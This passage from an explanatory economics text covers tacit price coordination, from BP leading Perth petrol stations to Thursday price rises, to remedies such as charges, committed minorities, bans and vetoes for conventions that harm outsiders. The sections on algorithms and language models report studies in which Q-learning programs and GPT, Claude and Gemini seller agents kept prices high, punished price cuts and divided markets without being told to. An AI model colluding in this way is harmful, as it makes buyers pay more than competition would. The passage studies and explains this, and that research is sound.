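A company can also teach its rivals a pricing pattern using only the prices it actually charges. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) documents this in Perth, Western Australia, using 1.6 million daily prices from 687 petrol stations between 2001 and 2015. Under a state scheme called Fuelwatch, every station had to submit its next day's price by 2 pm and keep to it for 24 hours. Retailers therefore set their prices simultaneously, but could see everyone's prices afterwards.

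Prices rose sharply every week or so and then drifted down as stations undercut each other. Until 2009, the rises could come on any day. BP, which ran about 22% of the stations, then gradually got the others to raise prices on Thursdays.

| When | What BP did | What its main rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2009 | Raised prices on Wednesdays | Followed on Thursdays |
| August to November 2009 | Kept to Wednesdays | Caltex moved to Fridays and the others followed |
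| December 2009 to February 2010 | Switched to Fridays | The weekly pattern became unstable |
| One week in March 2010 | Raised prices on Thursday | Began coordinating on Thursdays the next week |
| About ten weeks later | Tried Thursday again, after leading on Wednesdays in between | Caltex raised prices on Thursday, Coles and Woolworths on Friday |
| Further trials in 2011 and 2012 | Occasionally skipped its Wednesday rise | Raised prices on Thursday without waiting for BP |
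| From August 2012 | Raised prices on Thursdays | Did the same |

Raising prices first was initially expensive for BP. For four months in 2009, its petrol cost 10–15% more than its rivals' for two days every week. By January 2011, only 12 to 16 BP stations were raising prices first. Other stations could see from their Wednesday price how much to charge, and the typical Thursday price at each of BP's three main rivals matched it exactly in at least 90% of weeks.

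BP also led the others towards cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a litre each day between rises. Thursday's price then determined prices for the rest of the week, so a higher Thursday price raised the week's average. The Thursday rule is a correlated convention that uses the day of the week as its cue, and another day could have worked just as well.

The average retail margin was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were rising across Australia, so BP's pattern explains only part of the increase. Byrne and de Roos's estimates of the increase specific to Perth range from 1.00 to 3.49 cents a litre, or 50 cents to A$1.75 on a 50-litre tank.

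The companies may also have talked privately. But BP's repeated trials, and the different lengths of time its rivals took to respond, suggest that the rivals were learning from BP's prices.

Fuelwatch was supposed to help drivers find cheap petrol. In UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne says that its rule limiting stations to one price a day helped them coordinate. In Melbourne, where stations could change prices during the day, a similar transition took about five years because retailers kept bargaining over who would change prices when.

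### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

BP's managers presumably understood what they were doing, but a computer program may learn to keep prices high without such understanding. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this by placing two programs in the market described at the start of this section. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Like an urn learner, a Q-learner has no beliefs about its rival, but it takes into account later rewards as well as immediate ones.

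Each program keeps a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is its estimate of what it will earn from now on if it charges price a in state s, where the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from that round, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over every price a′ the program could charge next. The learning rate α determines how quickly the estimates change, and δ is the weight on future profit.

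Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, so that earning 33.8 in every round at the high price is worth about 675. Suppose also that the program's estimate for a price cut is 675. It cuts its price to 1.66 and earns 41.2, but the rival then lowers its own price, and the program's best estimate in the new state is only 500. Its estimate for the cut falls to 0.85 × 675 + 0.15 × (41.2 + 0.95 × 500), or about 651. This is less than the 675 for keeping its price high, so the program will then favour the high price.

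The programs usually chose the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes tried one at random, less and less often over time. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the profit the programs earned, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. The profit gain was typically between 70% and 90%. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their previous prices over the next few rounds.

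Critics object that high prices may just reflect poor learning. A program that has rarely tried a low price, or tried it only while its rival was still behaving erratically, may never learn that undercutting would be profitable. Workers who never apply for a job can hold similar mistaken beliefs. John Asker and colleagues found that the outcome can change substantially if the programs start with the information that lower prices sell more.

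Calvano and colleagues report that the programs punished price cuts, which we would have no reason to expect from programs that had merely failed to find a better price. This is good evidence of collusion in their experiment, but high prices in another experiment need the same test. Buyers pay the high price under either explanation.

A more practical objection is that these programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds of training and competitors can easily exploit them. Still, evidence from German petrol stations suggests that pricing software can raise prices in real markets too. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in how stations set prices to infer which ones had adopted the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have helped a station that adopted it alone, so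 the result suggests that competition weakened. But the study doesn't show which algorithms the stations used or whether they punished price cuts.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without long training in a market. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 play 300 rounds in the same market. Each agent saw its own costs, sales and profits, along with both sellers' past prices. It could leave notes for its own next round, but the two agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

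Agents given an extra reminder not to undermine profitability sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. Others were told instead that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and they charged 1.69 on average, with a profit gain of about 55%. When Fish and colleagues asked them, both kinds of agent already knew that undercutting increases sales, so the wording probably affected prices by changing what the agents focused on.

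Some agents warned in their notes against starting a price war, which suggests one reason for the high prices. To test this, Fish and colleagues replaced other notes with these warnings and reran the same rounds. The warnings raised prices by 0.039 on average, and notes about undercutting lowered them by about as much. Fear of a price war is therefore a cause of high prices, though a small one in this test. If the agents were calculating whether a price cut was worth the later punishment, telling them to prefer earlier profits should have lowered prices, but it did not.

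In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the reminder about profitability. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was 43%. GPT-5.2 colluded less successfully than GPT-4 had with the same instructions, but buyers still paid well above the competitive price. By the formula for buyers' gain, they lost at most about 28 of the 71.5 they would have had under competition.

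Results vary greatly between models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers compete using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, those using Claude or Gemini captured 72–79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, those using DeepSeek 24%, and those using GPT none. But the GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level, so buyers did not benefit from the sellers' lack of extra profit.

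Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from how each model behaved separately, while those that included Claude were less so. The model that raised prices gained least from the result, the same problem BP faced when it went first. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports a similar division among five GPT-4 firms that chose how much to produce. A few kept prices up by producing less, and all earned at least the competitive profit, though some earned more than others.

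*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents generally weakened collusion. Differences in model size were an exception, because the smaller model could follow the larger one's price. Agents may also divide up customers instead of matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers of several products divided up the market without being told to, much as the spectrum bidders divided up licences.

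These experiments show that language models can keep prices high without being told to collude, but not how often they do so in real markets, where there are more sellers and conditions keep changing. However, real agents may be able to send each other messages, and Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models used messages to collude.

### Coordination without an agreement

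US competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but not charging a high price or raising a price after seeing a competitor do so. Byrne and de Roos explain that the law mainly targets direct communication, usually in words. They argue that firms can also communicate through prices, and quote the economist James Friedman, who wrote in 1971 that colluding firms "converse in a code, as it were".

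In the airline case, the Department of Justice argued that the airlines had used dates and codes to negotiate, and that accepting a proposal this way created an illegal agreement under the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing. It separately accused them of operating a system that made coordination unnecessarily easy. The settlement still allowed each airline to consider its competitors' publicly available fares when setting its own.

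This approach works best when a signal has no ordinary commercial purpose. A bidder doesn't need the digits 378 to bid for Waterloo, and passengers get little use from a fare that an airline withdraws before selling a ticket. BP's Wednesday prices are a harder case because drivers paid them.

Learning algorithms are an even harder case, because their owners may neither want collusion nor know that it is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered no. Two merchants could both rely on that answer and still charge more than they would under competition. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company may therefore have to understand its pricing software to show that it takes the law seriously. Prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement between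 the sellers.

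## Changing a convention that harms outsiders

Competition law is one way to protect outsiders from a harmful convention. Other remedies act directly on the process that keeps the convention going. Charges change the participants' payoffs so that their learning responds to the harm. A committed minority changes what participants expect of each other. Bans and vetoes change what participants can gain from an act, or who decides whether it goes ahead.

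### Charging for the harm

The economist William Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, proposed charging people for the harm they are currently causing. Suppose a share xⱼ of the population chooses act j and earns Fⱼ, and O is the combined effect on outsiders. Anyone who chooses act i then pays

Pᵢ = −Σⱼ xⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ − ∂O/∂xᵢ

The first term is the loss that one more person choosing i causes other participants, and the second is the loss to outsiders. After the charge, act i earns

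Fᵢ − Pᵢ = ∂(Σⱼ xⱼFⱼ + O)/∂xᵢ

The expression in brackets is total welfare, so the acts that add most to total welfare now have the highest payoffs. Total welfare becomes the potential function, and it never falls as people move towards acts with higher payoffs.

In the earlier game, two players each earn 7 if they match on H and 5 if they match on L, while the outsider gets −6 under H and 4 under L. The outsider is therefore 10 worse off under H. If the two players split a charge of 10 whenever they match on H, each pays 5 and keeps only 2. When a share x of the population chooses H, H then earns 2x on average and L earns 5(1 − x), so H does better only if x is above 5/7. The charge shrinks H's basin of attraction from 7/12 of the starting points to 2/7.

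The charge also makes L risk dominant. If players consult 12 past choices, four mistakes are now enough to dislodge H, while dislodging L takes nine. If the outsider receives the charge, he ends up with 4 under H, the same as under L.

This charge is simpler than Sandholm's because it ignores meetings where the players fail to match. The outsider gets 0 in those meetings, which is 4 less than under L. If each player also paid 2 for a failed match, H would do better whenever x was above 7/11, or 64%. Sandholm's formula gives the same tipping point, which is also where total welfare is lowest. This point is less favourable to L than 5/7 because the first people to abandon H often fail to match and would be charged for it.

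Under either charge, a population that starts with everyone choosing H will stay there. Sandholm's guarantee of the best outcome holds only if total welfare is concave, which rules out separate peaks. Total welfare is concave in his models of congested roads and pollution, but in the H and L game it has one peak of 8 where everyone chooses H and another of 14 where everyone chooses L. Someone who switches to L alone earns nothing, so H remains an equilibrium unless the charge for matching on H exceeds 7. Two players who match on H would then pay more than 14 between them for a loss of 10. The charge could be temporary, though, because L spreads without it once fewer than 5/12 of people choose H.

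*Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) uses rare mistakes to solve the problem of multiple peaks. If people usually choose the act with the highest payoff after the charge, and make mistakes less often when they would lose more payoff, the population eventually spends nearly all its time at the highest peak. However, the wait can grow exponentially with population size. Sandholm hoped the scheme could work faster where people deal mainly with their neighbours, but left this for future research.

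Whoever sets the charge must know how much harm each act does and how many people choose it. They don't need to know people's private preferences or which outcome is best, because the charge changes as behaviour changes. This helps on a road network, where the alternative is to ask all drivers what they want, assign them routes and punish those who disobey. It helps less when participants hide what they are doing, as burglars and colluding sellers do.

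Charges also assume that people respond to payoffs. In *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the Derung people of southern China, who follow a rule for dividing the harvest even though they dislike it. The Derung follow it mainly because it is traditional, and don't expect punishment or coordination failures if they break it. Yan and colleagues conclude that incentive-based policies may change such norms less than expected.

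### Committed minorities

If a population stays with H because everyone expects it, a group that always chooses L can change those expectations. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large such a group has to be. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten populations of 20 to 30, which played a naming game like the one Centola and Baronchelli had used. Once a population had agreed on a name for a face, the researchers added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

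In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough for the new name to succeed instead of fail.

A minority can change the convention with less than 50% of the population, even though the two names are equally good, because people see only a small sample of what others do. Suppose everyone remembers their last 12 partners and uses whichever name was more common among them, choosing at random after a tie. If 25% of people are committed to the new name, about 3.4% of the others will switch because they happen to have met enough committed people. These converts make the new name more common, so more people switch. With a committed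 minority of 20%, the process stalls when only about 1.5% of the others have switched.

The same calculation works for the H and L game. The table shows how large a committed minority has to be in a large population where everyone else chooses whatever earns them most.

| Change | If people know what everyone is doing | If people remember 12 partners |
|---|---|---|
| From one name to an equally good one | 50% | 24% |
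| From H to L | 58% | 33% |
| From H to L, with a charge of 5 | 29% | 8% |
| From L to H | 42% | 16% |
| From L to H, with a charge of 5 | 71% | 48% |

Charges and committed minorities therefore work much better together. In this model, neither a charge of 5 nor a minority of 10% would dislodge H alone, but the two together would. The exact figures depend on how much people remember, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold.

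### When change would help the participants

The confederates had nothing to lose, but people who abandon a real convention early usually do. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied whether anyone would switch first. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each round, students met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one they came to earn more from green. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger if most of the society was choosing the other colour.

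A player who prefers green should switch once a share ½ − b/(2p) of the society has done so, where b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the largest penalty. The researchers predicted that societies would change if this threshold was below about 35%. They ran six societies under each set of conditions.

| Condition | Threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
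| Standard version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

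The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. Players who could set the penalties themselves raised them over time, often after a failed match had cost them money. Participants may therefore punish the people trying to free them from a bad convention. Most of those who led the way would have earned more if everyone had always chosen blue.

The poll worked because it showed players that others also wanted to change, as the survey results did for husbands in Riyadh. A poll would probably do less to change a convention like H, which the participants prefer. In that case b is negative and the threshold is above 50%. The poll might even strengthen the convention by showing how many people like it.

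### Who talks to whom

A minority's influence also depends on its members' connections. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated naming games among 10,000 agents, whose choices followed patterns extracted from four language models. In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five contacts, while a few had up to 100. The researchers then added agents that never changed their word.

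The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% when they were placed at random, 3% when they had the most contacts and 35% when they had the fewest. The share also varied greatly with the model and the pair of words. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and a few changed only if every agent was committed. The agents had only two words to choose from and nothing was at stake for outsiders, so the results are better evidence that position matters than of the exact share needed.

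### Whom to persuade

People also differ in how readily they follow others. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) argue in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* that these differences can stop change from spreading and can make it a mistake to start with the people who are easiest to persuade.

Suppose ten people follow a harmful custom. The first would stop once one other person had stopped, the second once two had, and so on up to the ninth. The tenth would stop only if someone persuaded him. A campaign can approach only one of them.

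Suppose ten people follow a convention that harms outsiders. The first will stop once one other person has stopped, the second once two others have, and so on. A campaign can persuade one of them to stop without waiting for the others. If it persuades the first person, nobody else follows, because the second is waiting for two people to stop. If it persuades the tenth, the first person follows, then the second, and eventually all ten have stopped. In general, if it persuades person k, k people stop, including person k. The people who are easiest to persuade would have followed anyway if the campaign had persuaded someone more reluctant.

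However, the tenth person is probably also the hardest to persuade. If the chance of success falls steadily from 100% for the first person to 10% for the tenth, approaching either of them leads one person to stop on average, while approaching someone at random leads 2.2 people to stop. In Efferson, Vogt and Fehr's simulations, a random sample was likewise the most reliable choice when people mixed mainly with others who shared their attitudes. Yet campaigns against genital cutting have often started with the families and communities most open to change.

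People's attitudes before the campaign mattered more than whom it targeted. If most people were very resistant, few followed those who had been persuaded, whoever they were. This is discouraging for outsiders, because people who profit from a convention are likely to resist changing it.

Group identity is a further obstacle to changing a convention. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment around the 2020 US elections in which people earned money by making the same choice. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable* explains that the researchers waited until each group had settled on one option, then gave a random half of its members strong incentives to choose the other. Groups switched quickly when the options had neutral labels. When the options carried partisan political images instead, the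 same incentives did not reliably make groups switch, even though the images did not affect anyone's pay.

### Bans and fines

A ban can in principle remove a convention without anyone having to switch first. H stops being an equilibrium only if the expected fine exceeds 7. If the authorities catch one in ten matches on H, each player's fine must be more than 70.

Legislators who ban a convention need to know less about the harm than someone who sets a charge, because they only have to know which convention is worse. But a ban can't adjust if the harm varies. If the outsider gained 3 from H instead of losing 6, total welfare would be 17 under H and 14 under L, so banning H would lower welfare by 3. Legislators also have to describe the forbidden act precisely enough for courts to recognise it, which is difficult when sellers coordinate through ordinary prices.

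People may also defy a ban if they see it as an attack on their group. In 1956, a council of male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many people regarded the council as a tool of the colonial authorities, and thousands broke the ban over the next three years. Some girls cut each other with razor blades. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr interpret the defiance partly as an assertion of cultural identity. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that laws that do change norms often result from attitudes that were already changing.

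### A voice or a veto for outsiders

Outsiders could also take part in the decision, for example by publicly asking the players to choose L. The request leaves the players' payoffs unchanged but gives them a shared cue. A player who expects the other to comply earns 5 by complying and nothing by refusing, so even selfish players may comply. But they may instead expect each other to ignore the request, and both earn more if they both ignore it.

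A stronger remedy than the ban is a veto, which lets the outsider cancel any match on H and leave everyone with nothing. An outsider who would lose 6 will always cancel. H then earns 0 while L earns 5(1 − x), so L spreads from any starting point where at least a few people choose it. An outsider who would gain 3 from H has no reason to cancel, so the veto avoids the ban's weakness in that case.

No official has to measure the harm, because outsiders only need to know whether they would lose. But buyers may not realise that sellers are coordinating, and a six-year-old girl cannot refuse her parents. Someone else would have to act for them, and would need to know about the harm.

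A veto can also prevent conventions that do more good than harm. If H raised each player's payoff by 20 and lowered the outsider's by 1, the outsider would still cancel it unless the players paid him not to. If a hundred outsiders each had a veto, each could hold out for most of the players' gain.

### Using the same tools to do harm

People can use most of these methods to spread a harmful convention too. The harmful convention H is easier to introduce than L because it gives the participants a higher payoff. By the calculation above, replacing L with H takes a minority of only 16%, while replacing H with L takes 33%. Centola and colleagues mention research suggesting that the Chinese government pays people to join online discussions anonymously and steer the conversation away from complaints. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, an attacker could overturn a useful convention by controlling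 a few well-connected agents.

Rules can also backfire. Perth limited petrol retailers to one price a day, which helped them coordinate. If people who profit from a bad convention had a veto, they could block its replacement.

If a charge on H stays in place after the population has moved to L, the committed minority needed to bring H back rises from 16% to 48%. A temporary charge may therefore be enough to end a harmful convention, but not to keep it from returning.
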